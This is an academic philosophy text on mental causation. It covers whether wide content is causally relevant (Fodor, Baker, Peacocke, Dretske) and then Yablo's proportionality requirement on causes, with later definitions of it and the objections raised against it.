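This shows that "for water" differs from "bought on a Tuesday", but not that the difference between water and twater matters to the arm. The restricted repair also allows explanations that are too specific. If a bull charges at any red cape, we can still explain its charge by saying that the cape was scarlet, because being scarlet isn't being red with something added on. Program explanation has no good way to show that the environmental part of content is relevant to the movement that the twins share.

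### Movements and actions

Jackson and Pettit considered more than bare movements. One of their examples is behavior directed at a cup of coffee. A different description of what a person does can change which properties explain it.

Suppose a man reaches for a cup of coffee on his right. If the cup had been on his left, a different neural state would have contracted different muscles, and his hand would still have gone to the cup. The actual neural state explains why his arm followed a particular path. His wanting the coffee and seeing where it is explain why his hand goes to the cup, wherever the cup is.

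Internal duplicates can also differ in whether they reach a cup. A man might wear glasses with prisms that shift everything he sees a few inches to the right, while his twin, without prisms, sees a cup that really is where the man's cup appears to be. Their brains send the same commands, but the twin's hand touches the cup and the man's touches the table. People who wear such prisms soon adapt and reach accurately again, using different commands from before. The commands alone do little to explain why the man's hand reaches *the cup*.

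People sometimes knock cups over by accident, so not every movement that ends at a cup is directed at it. Crawford, in other work on explaining actions, counts an action as directed at an object when it is intentional under a description that includes a term for that object. He credits Christopher Peacocke's "Indispensability Thesis" (1981), according to which a set of attitudes can't satisfactorily explain why someone acts on a particular object unless it includes a demonstrative thought about that object, such as *that cup*. A general desire for coffee wouldn't explain why someone picked up this cup and not the one beside it.

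These considerations support the relevance of thoughts about particular objects and places, but they do less for thoughts about kinds. The man's hand would have gone to the same place if the cup had held some other substance that looks and tastes like coffee. To bring in the kind, we have to describe the action in a way that mentions it, as when we say that Oscar reaches *for water*. Twin Oscar never reaches for water, so he no longer seems to be a counterexample. Yablo chooses not to rely on such descriptions, and Fodor argues that they can't show that wide content has any causal power.

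### Fodor's modal argument

Fodor gave this argument in "A Modal Argument for Narrow Content" (1991). As Macdonald points out in *Externalism and Norms* (1998), Fodor accepts in his paper that ordinary contents are wide. He denies that a scientific psychology should use them to classify mental states when explaining behavior.

He begins by granting that Oscar reaches for water and his twin for twater, and that the difference between their desires is responsible for this, in the sense that if Oscar had desired twater, he would have reached for twater. He must then say when a difference between causes that is responsible for a difference between effects counts as a difference in *causal power*.

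Fodor answers that a difference between causes counts as a difference in causal power only if its connection to the difference between their effects isn't a conceptual truth. The sun and a lamp might cause exactly similar burns, but only the sun's would be sunburn. This doesn't show that the sun has a power to damage skin that the lamp lacks, because "sunburn" just means a burn that the sun caused. According to Fodor, "reaching for water" works the same way. It's a conceptual truth that a desire for water leads to water-directed behavior and a desire for twater to twater-directed behavior, so the difference between the desires isn't a difference in causal power.

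Stephen Stich objected that this condition is easy to evade. In his example, as Baker reports it, water happens to be President Bush's favorite drink. It isn't a conceptual truth that thoughts about Bush's favorite drink lead to water-directed behavior, so Fodor's condition would not rule out a difference in causal power between thoughts about Bush's favorite drink and thoughts about twater. Fodor therefore added a second requirement. If being concerned with Bush's favorite drink is a property of all water-directed behavior, then it follows conceptually that Oscar's behavior has that property if his thoughts are about water, and this also disqualifies the difference. By contrast, if thinking about topology gives someone headaches, it doesn't follow conceptually that his thinking about topology leads to something painful. Headaches are painful, but thinking about topology might not have caused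 them.

Being a planet meets Fodor's condition, since it isn't a conceptual truth that planets move in ellipses. So the condition doesn't stop astronomers from classifying things as planets.

The condition may exclude too much. It is just as much a conceptual truth that a desire for milk leads to reaching for milk. So the difference between wanting water and wanting milk shouldn't be a difference in causal power either, with respect to what people reach *for*. Fodor can reply that people who want milk go to the refrigerator and people who want water go to the tap, and that this difference is contingent. But this defends content by pointing to movements, and the twins' movements are alike. *Causal powers and conceptual connections* (1992) makes the more basic criticism that Fodor interprets his own condition inconsistently, and that no consistent interpretation gives the results he wants.

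Baker offers a counterexample in which a difference in wide content does meet the condition. In English, "jade" refers to two minerals, jadeite and nephrite. She imagines another community in which a word that sounds the same refers only to jadeite. Two internal duplicates, one from each community, appear on quiz shows at home, and neither knows that there are two minerals. Each host holds up a piece of nephrite, and each contestant says "The stone is jade." The English speaker is right and wins the grand prize, while her twin is wrong and loses. Their beliefs differ only in wide content, and that difference is responsible for one answer's winning and the other's losing. The connection between the difference in content and the difference in outcome is not conceptual, since a belief with the same truth conditions wouldn't win anything outside a quiz show. Baker adds that winning has further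 effects, such as allowing the English speaker to retire.

The example meets Fodor's condition, but the *belief* probably does not make the difference. Suppose the losing contestant had been in the other studio. She would have made the same sounds, and the host there would have declared her the winner. The prize seems to depend on the sounds she makes and the language the host speaks.

Baker replies that if we decide whether a relational property matters by putting a thing and its duplicate in the same surroundings, being a planet won't matter either. A duplicate of Mars drifting between the stars doesn't orbit anything, but it would if it were where Mars is. Baker concludes that metaphysical objections to wide content either fail or count against relational properties in general.

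I think her conclusion is right about Fodor's tests, but the tests leave out a difference between planets and desires. The sun is pulling on Mars now, but the water Oscar drank as a child isn't acting on his arm now, and any influence it has on his movement passes through N. So showing that some relational properties affect what their bearers do isn't enough to show that wide content does.

### Peacocke on what wide content explains

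Fodor's sunburn-like cases show that citing a desire for water does little to explain why a reaching is *for water*, since the desire is part of what makes it a reaching for water. A defender of wide content could instead describe the effect without mentioning anyone's mind, by saying that Oscar's hand closed around a glass of H2O. The desire's connection to that effect is contingent, because Oscar might have missed. But, as with the tap in Fodor's earlier argument, Twin Oscar would have got H2O too if he had just arrived on Earth, still wanting twater.

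Peacocke's "Externalist Explanation" (1993) is the best-known attempt to say what wide states explain if they don't explain bare movements. He holds that they explain relational facts about what people do, such as a person's reaching toward a certain place or walking toward a certain tree. The example of the man and the coffee cup fits this proposal well. Extending it to kinds like water is easier if we consider many actions together. Over a year, Oscar drinks from taps, wells and streams, and asks for water in restaurants. These actions have few movements in common, but nearly all get him H2O.

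A critic could explain the same pattern by saying that Oscar is in N and that the clear liquid around him is H2O. This explanation has the advantage of also covering Twin Oscar's first months on Earth, but it applies only to people in N. The explanation that cites a desire for water also covers the chemist, the child and the woman on the planet with brown water, who all get H2O while in different internal states. So the wide explanation does better than the internal one when we compare different thinkers, each in familiar surroundings, but worse when we move a single thinker from place to place.

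### Dretske on why the internal state controls the movement

Dretske, whose soprano and vending machine examples illustrate the threat from within, also offers an answer to it. In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), he distinguishes the *triggering* cause of an event from its *structuring* cause. When a room cools, a metal strip in the thermostat bends, closes a circuit and turns on the furnace. The drop in temperature is the triggering cause. The electrician's wiring is a structuring cause, because it makes the strip's bending turn on the furnace and not the garage lights. She wired it that way because the strip's shape indicates the temperature.

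Dretske thinks learning can do what the electrician did. Suppose an internal state B occurs in young Oscar when there is water in front of him. When he reaches while in B, he gets a drink that relieves his thirst, so B gradually comes to control reaching. If B hadn't indicated water, reaching would not have paid off, and B would not have acquired this control. So the fact that B indicated water helps explain why B now causes Oscar's arm to move. For Dretske, behavior is the whole process of an internal state causing a movement, and content explains why that process takes place.

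On this account, content and neurons don't compete, because B's neural properties explain why the arm moves now, while what B indicated explains why B has that effect. The environment also has a causal role, since H2O relieved Oscar's thirst and so contributed to the process that connected B to his arm.

The idle-component objection still applies to some extent. XYZ relieved Twin Oscar's thirst just as well as water relieved Oscar's, and it connected B to his arm in the same way. Perhaps B came to control reaching because it indicated a drinkable liquid, and that the liquid was water is a needless detail. Dretske can reply that the drinkable liquid in Oscar's history was in fact water, but a detail can be true and still irrelevant to the explanation, as the ladder's having been bought on a Tuesday is.

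Dretske's account also fits some desires and beliefs better than others. A child who has often reached for water has the right kind of history, but a woman who buys a train ticket because she believes that Venice is sinking had never been rewarded for acting on that belief. He would have to explain her purchase through simpler states whose connections with behavior she did learn, and it is much harder to say which past successes gave her belief its control over what she does.

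## How the proportionality requirement works

In "Mental Causation" (1992), Yablo describes a pigeon named Sophie who has learned to peck at red things and at nothing else. Someone shows her a scarlet patch, and she pecks. We could explain this by saying that the patch was red or that it was scarlet. Both explanations pass Jackson and Pettit's invariance test, because Sophie would have pecked no matter which pigment had made the patch red or scarlet. Still, "red" seems the better explanation, because "scarlet" leaves out that she would also have pecked at a crimson patch. It would be worse to say that she pecked because the patch was colored, since she would have ignored a green one.

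Yablo holds that a cause should be *proportional* to its effect. Roughly, it should be neither more specific nor more general than the effect requires.

### Determinables and determinates

Red is a *determinable*, and scarlet is one of its *determinates*, because being scarlet is a specific way of being red. Being square is a specific way of being quadrangular. The terms are relative, so red is also a determinate of being colored. Anything that has a determinate also has its determinable, but something can have the determinable without having that determinate. Yablo extends the distinction to events. If Socrates guzzled the hemlock, his guzzling it was a determinate of his drinking it.

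The exclusion principle gives absurd results in such cases. The patch's being scarlet guaranteed that Sophie would peck, and being scarlet is not the same property as being red. If that made being red irrelevant, being scarlet would be irrelevant too, because the patch had some still more exact shade. Yablo concludes that the principle doesn't apply to determinables and their determinates, "for we know that they are not causal rivals" (quoted in Harbecke 2013, *Mental Causation and the New Compatibilism*).

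So scarlet doesn't exclude red from the explanation, but we don't yet know which is the better candidate for the cause.

### Enough and required

Yablo compares the candidates by asking which screens off which. In symbols, x screens off y from an effect e when

(x & ∼y) □→ e

where "□→" stands for "if the first had been so, the second would have been so".

A survey of the literature, *Proportionality in Causation, Part I*, sets out the definitions that Yablo gave in 1997. They apply this relation to a candidate cause and its more and less specific versions:

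- c is *enough* for e if c screens off each of its determinates. For every determinate d of c, (c & ∼d) □→ e.
- c is *required* for e if none of its determinables screens it off. For no determinable g of c is it true that (g & ∼c) □→ e.
- c is *proportional* to e if it is both enough and required.

The patch's redness was enough for Sophie to peck, because she would still have pecked if the patch had been red but not scarlet. Redness was also required, because she would not have pecked if the patch had been colored but not red. Its being scarlet was not required, since redness screens it off, and its being colored was not enough.

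An example of Woodward's has a threshold, which makes the comparisons easier to check. A platform can support up to 1,000 kilograms. Someone puts a 1,600-kilogram load of bricks on it, and it collapses. Consider three candidate causes:

| Candidate cause | Is it enough? | Is it required? |
|---|---|---|
| The load weighed over 800 kg | No. If it had weighed over 800 kg but not over 1,000 (say, 900), the platform would have held. | Yes. If it had weighed over 500 kg but not over 800 (say, 700), the platform would have held. |
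| The load weighed over 1,000 kg | Yes. If it had weighed over 1,000 kg but not exactly 1,600 (say, 1,300), the platform would still have collapsed. | Yes. If it had weighed over 800 kg but not over 1,000 (say, 900), the platform would have held. |
| The load weighed exactly 1,600 kg | Yes. If it had weighed 1,600 kg but consisted of sand, the platform would still have collapsed. | No. If it had weighed over 1,000 kg but not exactly 1,600 (say, 1,300), the platform would still have collapsed. |

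The answer is "yes" only if every such comparison is favorable. The load's weighing over 1,000 kilograms passes both tests because any load above that weight would have broken the platform and any lighter load would not have. Weighing over 800 kilograms is too general, and weighing exactly 1,600 kilograms is too specific.

These tests also deal with the blue label that the invariance test let through. In his later work, Yablo compares a state with its *parts*, where a weaker state counts as part of a stronger one that includes it. On this usage redness is part of being scarlet, and also part of being red and round. Containing boiling water is part of containing boiling water and having a blue label. The flask would still have cracked if it had contained boiling water and had no label, so the part screens off the whole. (We have to compare events that occupy the same time and place. Otherwise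 someone's throwing a rock *and its hitting the window* would be a more specific version of the throw, and the throw would not be enough to shatter the window, since a throw that missed would have left it intact.)

### Pain and the brain

Yablo conjectures that a mental state stands to its neural realizer as red stands to scarlet. If the mental supervenes on the neural, anyone in a neural state that realizes pain must be in pain. If pain is multiply realizable, someone can be in pain without being in that neural state. Red and scarlet are related in the same way, since a scarlet thing must be red but a red thing need not be scarlet. On this view, being in the neural state is a specific way of being in pain, and it doesn't exclude the pain from causing things, just as a thing's being scarlet doesn't exclude its redness from causing things.

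The analogy isn't perfect, because anyone who understands the word "scarlet" knows that scarlet things are red, whereas nobody could discover that a neural state is a way of being in pain just by thinking about neurons. Yablo replies that only the metaphysics matters to causation. Harbecke reports Yablo's example of an object at 95 degrees Celsius that has a complete microphysical property K. Having K guarantees that temperature, but nobody could learn this by analyzing the concept of K.

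Harbecke also argues that much of the criticism of the conjecture is misdirected. Nothing can be scarlet and bordeaux in the same place at the same time, for example, but a person could perhaps be in two neural states at once that each realize the same pain. Critics infer that pain is not a determinable of its realizers. According to Harbecke, Yablo uses colors only as a guide, and his argument is about events and their essences. The essence of an event consists of the properties without which it could not have occurred. The sudden blocking of a valve is essentially sudden, while the blocking of the valve might have been gradual. One event determines another if its essence includes all of the other's essence and more. A neural event can therefore determine a pain even if the two don't behave like shades and colors in every way.

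If the conjecture is right, pain has as good a claim as its realizer to be a cause, but not yet a better one. Yablo argues that the pain does have an advantage. He is answering an imagined opponent who says that we don't want two causes of a wince, and that nothing about choosing the pain makes up for the oddity of a nonphysical event causing a physical one. Suppose neural state B realizes a woman's pain, and she winces. If she had been in pain without being in B, some other neural state would have realized the pain, and she would presumably still have winced. So the pain screens off B from the wince, and B was not required. The pain was required, if a different sensation, such as mild warmth, would not have made her wince.

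Yablo says only that the pain is the better candidate *to the extent that* the woman would still have winced with a different neural realizer. If the next most likely realizer would have made her groan without wincing, pain would not have been enough. The better candidate also depends on which effect we want to explain. Another realizer might have made her wince a few milliseconds later or tightened her facial muscles in a slightly different order. So B may be the better candidate for causing the exact timing and order of the contractions, though the pain is the better candidate for causing *a wince*.

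### Other definitions

Other philosophers share Yablo's idea but define proportionality differently.

Michael Strevens (2004, 2008) doesn't use the word "proportionality", but on his account a proportional cause is, in effect, the most general condition that is causally sufficient for the effect. A load of exactly 1,600 kilograms is sufficient for the collapse, but so is a load of over 1,000 kilograms, which is a more general condition. A load of over 800 kilograms is more general still, but it isn't sufficient. So the proportional cause is again a load of over 1,000 kilograms. Laura Franklin-Hall's related account balances generality against how robust the cause makes the effect, so presumably a condition that made the effect slightly less certain could still be the best one to cite if it were much more general.

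Christian List and Peter Menzies (2009) don't compare a cause with its more general and more specific versions at all. They say that c makes a difference to e if two conditionals are true:

c □→ e and ∼c □→ ∼e

The first of these would be trivial on David Lewis's standard account of conditionals, which evaluates a conditional at the possible situations most similar to the actual one. If c actually occurred, the most similar situation is the actual one itself, so any two events that both occurred would satisfy it. List and Menzies avoid this by requiring that e occur in all the *relevantly* similar situations in which c occurs, including some that aren't actual.

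The platform collapses in all relevant situations where the load is over 1,000 kilograms, and holds in all the others. "Over 800 kilograms" fails the first condition because the platform would hold a 900-kilogram load. "Exactly 1,600 kilograms" fails the second because the platform would also collapse under 1,500 kilograms. This assumes that we can say which situations are relevant. A one-kilogram bomb would also have destroyed the platform, so List and Menzies need to exclude that possibility.

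List and Menzies's account can disagree with Yablo's. Jäger (2021), in *List and Menzies on High-Level Causation*, imagines that scientists put a crimson disk and a blue disk in a box, draw one at random and show it to Sophie. They draw the crimson disk, and she pecks. If the disk had not been crimson, it would have been blue, and she would not have pecked. So being crimson satisfies both conditionals, although it seems just as superfluous as before.

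We can change the platform example in the same way. Suppose the warehouse contains only a 1,600-kilogram crate and a 700-kilogram crate. If the load had not weighed exactly 1,600 kilograms, it would have weighed 700, and the platform would have held. List and Menzies's account then counts the exact weight as making a difference. Yablo's does not, because a load of another weight over 1,000 kilograms would also have broken the platform, whether or not the warehouse contained one.

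Yablo had already made this point about Socrates. Suppose Socrates was such a sloppy eater that he couldn't have drunk the hemlock without guzzling it. His death then depended on his guzzling, but drinking without guzzling would still have been enough to kill him. Jäger therefore adds Yablo's "required" condition to List and Menzies's account. In his strict version, if any more general event had happened without the cause c, the effect e *would not* have occurred, rather than merely might not have. He notes that this makes their second conditional redundant. The more general event could be one that occurs whatever happens, and then the condition simply means that e would not have occurred without c.

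There is also a simple way to define proportionality using probabilities, which the survey traces to Williamson. A candidate c is too specific insofar as e is likely even without c, and too general insofar as e is unlikely given c. Suppose the workers were equally likely to choose a load of 700, 900, 1,300 or 1,600 kilograms. The chance of collapse is then:

- 2/3 if the load is over 800 kilograms, and 0 if it isn't;
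- 1 if the load is over 1,000 kilograms, and 0 if it isn't;
- 1 if the load is exactly 1,600 kilograms, and 1/3 if it isn't.

"Over 1,000 kilograms" again does best, but these numbers depend on the list of possible loads. In the warehouse with two crates, the exact weight would do equally well.

### Fit between variables

Woodward asks a broader question, about which *variables* we should use. A variable has several possible values, and an equation specifies how the value of one depends on the value of another. Suppose we represent the collapse by a variable that is 1 if the platform collapses and 0 if it holds. We could represent the load in at least four ways:

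- *1,600 kilograms or 800 kilograms.* This gives the right result for both values, but it doesn't cover a load of any other weight.
- *1,600 kilograms or any other weight.* This covers every load, but an equation that links a collapse to a load of 1,600 kilograms and no collapse to any other weight is wrong about a 1,300-kilogram load.
- *The exact weight in kilograms.* This covers every load and can be completely accurate, but it distinguishes 1,300 from 1,600 kilograms, which makes no difference to whether the platform collapses.
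- *Over 1,000 kilograms or not.* This covers every load, is accurate, and makes no unnecessary distinctions.

Woodward originally counted all three virtues. He later stopped counting unnecessary distinctions against a variable, partly in response to criticism by Lawrence Shapiro and Elliott Sober. In *Proportionality*, a blog post about his book *Causation with a Human Face*, he describes two faults that a causal claim can have. It can state a dependence that doesn't exist, as when we say that Sophie pecked because the patch was colored. It can also omit, to varying degrees, dependence that it should represent, as when we say that she pecked because the patch was scarlet and so fail to convey that other reds would also have made her peck.

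This change removes much of the reason to prefer the general cause. *Proportionality and Causal Dependence*, Hitchcock's reply to Woodward, considers a 32-pound picture on a hook that can hold up to 20 pounds. We can explain the fall by saying that the picture weighed over 20 pounds, or by saying that it weighed 32 pounds and that the hook gives way if and only if the weight is over 20 pounds. The second explanation omits nothing. Hitchcock prefers the exact weight because it also helps us work out what the picture will cost to ship, whether he can lift it, and whether a 40-pound hook would hold it. A variable for being over 20 pounds is useful only for this hook.

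Woodward grants that the exact weight and the rule capture the dependence just as well, but he still thinks we often don't need the extra detail. The pressure of a dilute gas depends, to a very good approximation, on other large-scale variables such as its temperature and volume, so we can explain it without giving the positions of any molecules.

A critic can apply Hitchcock's point to the mind by citing neural state B as the cause of the wince and adding a rule that lists the neural states that lead to wincing. This explanation includes the fact that other states would have had the same effect. But the states on the list would mostly be the ones that realize pain, and it is not clear that anyone could say what they have in common, or extend the list to new cases, without mentioning pain. Pain probably can't be defined in terms of neurons as easily as "over 20 pounds" can be defined in terms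 of exact weights.

### Truth, explanation and what to say

Suppose someone says that Sophie pecked because the patch was scarlet. Philosophers who think its redness is a better explanation disagree about what is wrong with the scarlet explanation.

List, Menzies and Strevens treat proportionality as a condition on being a cause at all, so they deny that the patch's being scarlet caused the peck. This requires a fine-grained account of causes, since the patch's being scarlet and its being red must be different things if only one of them caused the peck. It also makes many ordinary causal claims false. If a newspaper reported that a 1,600-kilogram load had caused the platform to collapse, hardly anyone would ask for a correction. Touborg (2022), in *Relativizing proportionality to a domain of events*, calls this one of the main arguments against treating proportionality as a condition on causation,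 though she thinks proponents can answer it by developing an idea from Yablo's early work.

A less demanding view is that the claim about scarlet is true but explains less well. Woodward and Brad Weslake hold versions of this view. Jackson and Pettit in effect do too, since they think Fred's cough caused the conductor's annoyance, but the fact that *someone* coughed may explain it better. If proportionality is only about explanation, the woman's pain can explain her wince better than B does, while B is still a cause of it. That is a good reason to talk about pain, but it doesn't support Yablo's claim that pain is the better candidate for the role of cause.

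Thomas Bontly (2005) suggests that the problem with the claim about scarlet is conversational. We expect people to say as much as the occasion calls for and no more, so anyone who mentions the shade implies that it mattered. The claim can therefore be true and explanatory but misleading. Cei Maslen (2017) objects that the claim about scarlet isn't clearly more informative than the claim about red. If causes are sufficient for their effects, the claim about red tells us that any red patch would have made Sophie peck, which the claim about scarlet doesn't. She thinks that mentioning scarlet is misleading because it suggests the wrong contrast, that Sophie pecked because the patch was scarlet *rather than crimson*. On either account, someone who thinks pain never causes anything can accept all our preferences among such claims as facts about how we talk.

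It would help to know how people who aren't philosophers judge these claims, but when Woodward wrote his post, he knew of no study that had asked people to compare the claim about red with the claim about scarlet. The nearest evidence he cites is a series of experiments by Yunnwen Lien and Patricia Cheng (2000), which found that considerations like proportionality strongly influence people's causal judgments. The experiments show that people prefer more proportional causal claims, but not whether they regard less proportional ones as false.

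### How strict Yablo's requirement is

Writers often attribute the strictest of these views to Yablo. Hitchcock, for example, presents Yablo's requirement as implying that it is false that the picture fell because it weighed 32 pounds. Yablo is partly responsible, because his 2001 paper states the principle in the form "c causes e only if". But he introduces it there by saying that we want causes to be proportional to their effects "as far as possible". In 1992 he had written more explicitly that proportionality is not a necessary condition for causation, and that in a choice between two candidate causes "normally the more proportional candidate is to be preferred". In 2003 he added that it is "not to be pursued at all costs but traded off against naturalness". The survey quotes both remarks and calls it an error to attribute the strict view to him.

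He needs these qualifications because the square peg would also have stuck if it had been hexagonal and just as wide. Being more than an inch across screens off being square, so squareness is not strictly required. If naturalness also counts, we can cite the peg's shape without finding the most general description that would work.

The weaker principle is enough for Yablo's argument about pain, which only compares pain with its neural realizer. But it also weakens his conclusion to the claim that the pain, as the more proportional of the two, is normally the one to prefer. Someone who finds it very odd for a nonphysical event to move a face can accept this and reply that the case isn't normal.

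## Difficulties for the proportionality requirement

Yablo has reasons besides the square peg example to limit his proportionality requirement. On his account, the patch's redness is a better candidate for the cause of Sophie's peck than its being scarlet, because she would also have pecked at a crimson patch. But she might also have pecked if someone had offered her food. By the same reasoning, some condition more general than redness should be a better candidate than redness.

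### Causes that are too general

Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, describes such a condition: Sophie sees a red target, *or* gets food, *or* feels a tickle on her chin, *or* receives an electrical stimulus to her cerebellum. Suppose any of these would make her peck. The condition is then enough for the peck, and it screens off the redness, because she would still have pecked if the condition had held without a red target. It is therefore more proportional than redness, though nobody would offer it as an explanation. Philosophers call this the *disjunction problem* because the more proportional cause is a list of alternatives joined by "or".

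The problem arises for any effect that could have come about in several ways. Ecologists might explain a shortage of rabbits by last year's boom in foxes. But a flood, hunters, influenza or an earthquake that collapsed the warrens could also have reduced the rabbit population, so the proportional cause would be that one or another of these things happened. Franklin-Hall writes that such causes "induce a kind of explanatory hypoxia", because they leave out nearly everything about what occurred.

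The same goes for mental causes. The woman who winced in pain might also have winced at a mouthful of lemon juice. The disjunctive state of being in pain or tasting something sour then screens off the pain, just as the pain screens off neural state B. Unless something is wrong with the disjunction, Yablo's argument for preferring the pain to B also favors the disjunction over the pain.

Some candidate causes are too general even though they aren't lists. Socrates drank hemlock and died, but another lethal poison would also have killed him, so his drinking *some lethal poison* screens off his drinking hemlock. Bontly concluded that on Yablo's view even "Socrates' drinking hemlock caused his death" is probably false. Yablo himself had noticed a similar case, in which Lucy drops a rock on a sandcastle that any object with similar momentum would have flattened. If the proportional cause is that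 some such object hit the castle, the cause no longer includes Lucy. *Proportionality in Causation, Part II* reports Carolina Sartorio's objection that a requirement with this result would separate causation from moral responsibility.

Touborg, following Neil McDonnell, gives a case in which citing the general cause leaves out the fact we want to know. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a window, and Suzy's rock gets there first. Nearly everyone agrees that Suzy's throw broke the window and Billy's didn't. But *someone's* throwing a rock screens off Suzy's throw, so on the strict requirement neither child's throw is a cause.

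### Naturalness and cohesion

Yablo replied in 2003 by trading proportionality off against naturalness. In David Lewis's sense, a property is natural to the extent that the things that have it really resemble each other. Being an electron, for example, is far more natural than being an electron or a teapot. The list of things that make Sophie peck is slightly more proportional than redness but much less natural, so on this view redness is the better candidate for the cause.

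This works well for lists but less well for hemlock, since being a lethal poison is not obviously less natural than being hemlock. It may also work against Yablo's own conclusion about pain. Lewis thought the most natural properties were those of fundamental physics, and that other properties were less natural the harder they were to define in terms of these. By that standard, a single kind of neural state is probably more natural than pain, which many different physical states could realize, so naturalness would count in favor of B.

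Verónica Gómez Sánchez gives another reason not to measure naturalness by physics. Suppose someone trains a pigeon to peck at red things and at yellow things. Physicists then discover that all and only red or yellow things reflect a special kind of photon, though the pigeon's eyes respond to the light's frequency, not to the kind of photon. Being red or yellow has turned out to be fairly natural, but it seems no better as a cause of the pecking than before.

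Strevens appeals instead to *cohesion*, the similarity of the processes by which a cause's different realizers lead to the effect. He measures this similarity by fundamental physics. Brian Weatherson objects that psychologists and economists often give good explanations that cover physically very different processes. He thinks explanations need to be cohesive by the standards of the science in question. This suits a defender of pain's causal relevance, since by a psychologist's standards pains are alike and a pain is not much like a sour taste. But a critic who doubts that psychological properties cause anything has little reason to let psychologists set the standard.

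### Restricting the competition

Touborg develops a different reply, which Yablo suggested in 1992 and then dropped. Yablo's definitions compare a candidate cause with every more general and more specific event. Touborg compares it only with those in a limited domain of events, D, and holds that causation is relative to a domain. If D includes Socrates' drinking hemlock but no more general event, his drinking hemlock caused his death relative to D. If we add the more general event of his drinking some lethal poison to D, that event is the cause instead.

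On her account, conversation usually settles the domain. When Tom says that his sister is picking him up, people who didn't know he had a sister assume that he does. Similarly, people who hear that hemlock killed Socrates ignore the more general events. This explains Maslen's observation that it sounds fine to say that the load's weighing 1,600 kilograms caused the platform's collapse until someone suggests that its weighing over 1,000 kilograms did. The suggestion adds a competing cause to the domain. The domain also depends on our purposes. An engineer who wants to prevent another collapse needs a domain that includes the threshold. Someone deciding who should pay for the window needs one that includes Suzy's throw but not "someone's throw".

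Touborg argues that the requirement still excludes some candidate causes, though one might worry that any event could now count as a cause given a small enough domain. Hemlock and poison never both count as causes in the same domain, so Socrates' death never has two competing causes of this kind. And asking whether the pain or the brain state made someone flinch puts both in the domain, where only the pain counts as a cause.

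Her account makes the ordinary claims true. But a neurologist who never mentions pain can truly say that B caused the wince, and someone who also mentions sour tastes may be able to displace the pain as the cause. The pain's advantage over B then depends on which events we have reason to consider, which is a weaker claim than Yablo's opponent expected to have to refute.

### Scarlet or cyan

Woodward's version of the requirement concerns variables, and Franklin-Hall argues that it cannot even establish that red is better than scarlet. In 2010, Woodward asked that a cause variable convey accurate information about when the effect will and won't occur, and that each change in its value go with a change in the effect. Franklin-Hall points out that "she pecked because it was scarlet" is incomplete until we say what the patch would have been otherwise. There are at least two ways to set up the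 variable:

- *Scarlet or cyan.* Changing the patch from scarlet to cyan changes a peck to no peck.
- *Red or not red.* Changing the patch from red to not red also changes a peck to no peck.

Each variable has two values, which match the two values of the effect. Both therefore satisfy Woodward's condition, so the condition gives us no reason to prefer red. We can construct a rival variable like this for any event by pairing the exact circumstances before it with some other exact circumstances in which it would not have happened.

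The natural response is that "scarlet or cyan" leaves out green, crimson and every other color, just as "1,600 kilograms or 800 kilograms" left out other loads. But if it is better to cover more possibilities, the list that includes food and tickling is better still.

Franklin-Hall also considers whether *stability* could help. A causal relationship is stable if it would still hold under many background conditions. Redness makes Sophie peck only if there is light and her optic nerve works, while food might need moving air to carry its smell. The relationship between the whole list and pecking holds only if all these conditions are met, so it is less stable than the relationship between redness and pecking. But we can add the conditions to the list, which would then include, for example, a red target *with light and a working optic nerve* and food *with moving air*. The new variable matches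 the effect, covers every possibility and depends on no background conditions, but it tells us little more than that Sophie was in one of the situations in which she would peck.

McDonald, in *The Proportionality of Common Sense Causal Claims*, answers by restricting the variables before comparing them. A variable must be *exhaustive*, meaning the object must have at least one of its values, and *exclusive*, meaning the object can have at most one. "Scarlet or cyan" is not exhaustive, because a paint chip could be olive green. Exhaustiveness requires covering only the chip's possible colors, not every way of making a pigeon peck, so it doesn't support the list. Exclusivity rules the list out, since Sophie can see a red target and get food at the same time. Seeing the target and getting food belong in separate variables, and we can hold one fixed while we change the other.

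McDonald treats hemlock similarly. Socrates could have eaten a hemlock salad and drunk hemlock with it, so eating and drinking belong in separate variables. If we hold fixed that he eats none, whether he drinks it makes the difference to whether he dies. If instead his jailer could afford either the leaves or the drink but not both, eating and drinking are values of one variable, and the proportional cause is his *consuming* hemlock. McDonald thinks we would naturally say this too.

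This is a good answer to Franklin-Hall, but it has two consequences that Yablo might not welcome. If the only paint factory nearby makes nothing but scarlet and cyan chips, then "scarlet or cyan" is exhaustive, and a chip's being scarlet counts as the cause of the peck. Jäger's box with one crimson disk and one blue disk is a similar case, and he thought the verdict was wrong. Exclusivity may also make the neural state a cause of the wince. If someone could be in two neural states at once that each realize the same pain, these states belong in separate variables too. If we hold fixed that the woman is not in the other state, whether she is in B makes the difference to whether she winces. B is then as good a cause of the wince as drinking hemlock was of Socrates' death.

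### Causes that the comparisons miss

Yablo's tests compare a candidate only with more general and more specific versions of itself. *Proportionality in Causation, Part II* describes a case, also due to Gómez Sánchez, in which this is a serious limitation. A coin falls and makes a certain sound. Its size and shape affect the sound, but its monetary value doesn't. Yet if its value had been different, it would have been a different sort of coin, with a slightly different size or shape, and would have sounded different. The value is neither a more general nor a more specific version of the size and shape, since a government could mint coins of the same size and shape with another value. So the tests never compare the value with the size and shape, and they don't rule the value out.

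Oscar's brain state does not guarantee that he desires water, just as the makeup of Dretske's coin does not guarantee that it is a quarter. A defender of wide content therefore needs to explain how the two cases differ.

The tests can also be too demanding. Some physically possible ways of showing Sophie a red target involve a stray particle energetic enough to kill her before she pecks. Strictly speaking, a red target is therefore not enough for a peck, and a normal red target, with no such particle, meets the tests better. Hardly any cause would be enough if every physical possibility counted, so Yablo has to ignore remote ones. That seems reasonable, but it makes the verdicts depend on a judgment about which possibilities are remote.

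### Whether pain is to brain states as red is to scarlet

Yablo's conjecture that neural states are specific ways of being in pain also faces a well-known objection, which Eric Funkhouser raised in 2006. Shades of red differ from one another in hue, saturation and brightness, the same respects in which colors in general can differ. Pains differ in intensity, quality and felt location, but two people could have pains that are exactly alike in these respects even though different neural states realize them. The neural differences are not differences in how the pains feel, so it is odd to call the two neural states more specific kinds of pain.

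Harbecke's defense of Yablo suggested that the tests require only that B guarantees pain and that pain can occur without B, not the full analogy. Dropping the analogy preserves the tests but removes some of Yablo's support for the claim that pain and B don't compete. We were confident that red and scarlet don't compete because scarlet is a way of being red. Without the analogy, we need another reason to think the same of pain and B.

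Sydney Shoemaker offers one. Schroer explains in *Can determinable properties earn their keep?* that, on Shoemaker's view, the causal powers of red are a subset of those of scarlet, and the causal powers of a mental property are a subset of those of each physical property that realizes it. An instance of red is then in a sense part of an instance of scarlet. We don't usually think a whole and its part compete to cause something, so a pain and its physical realizer needn't compete either.

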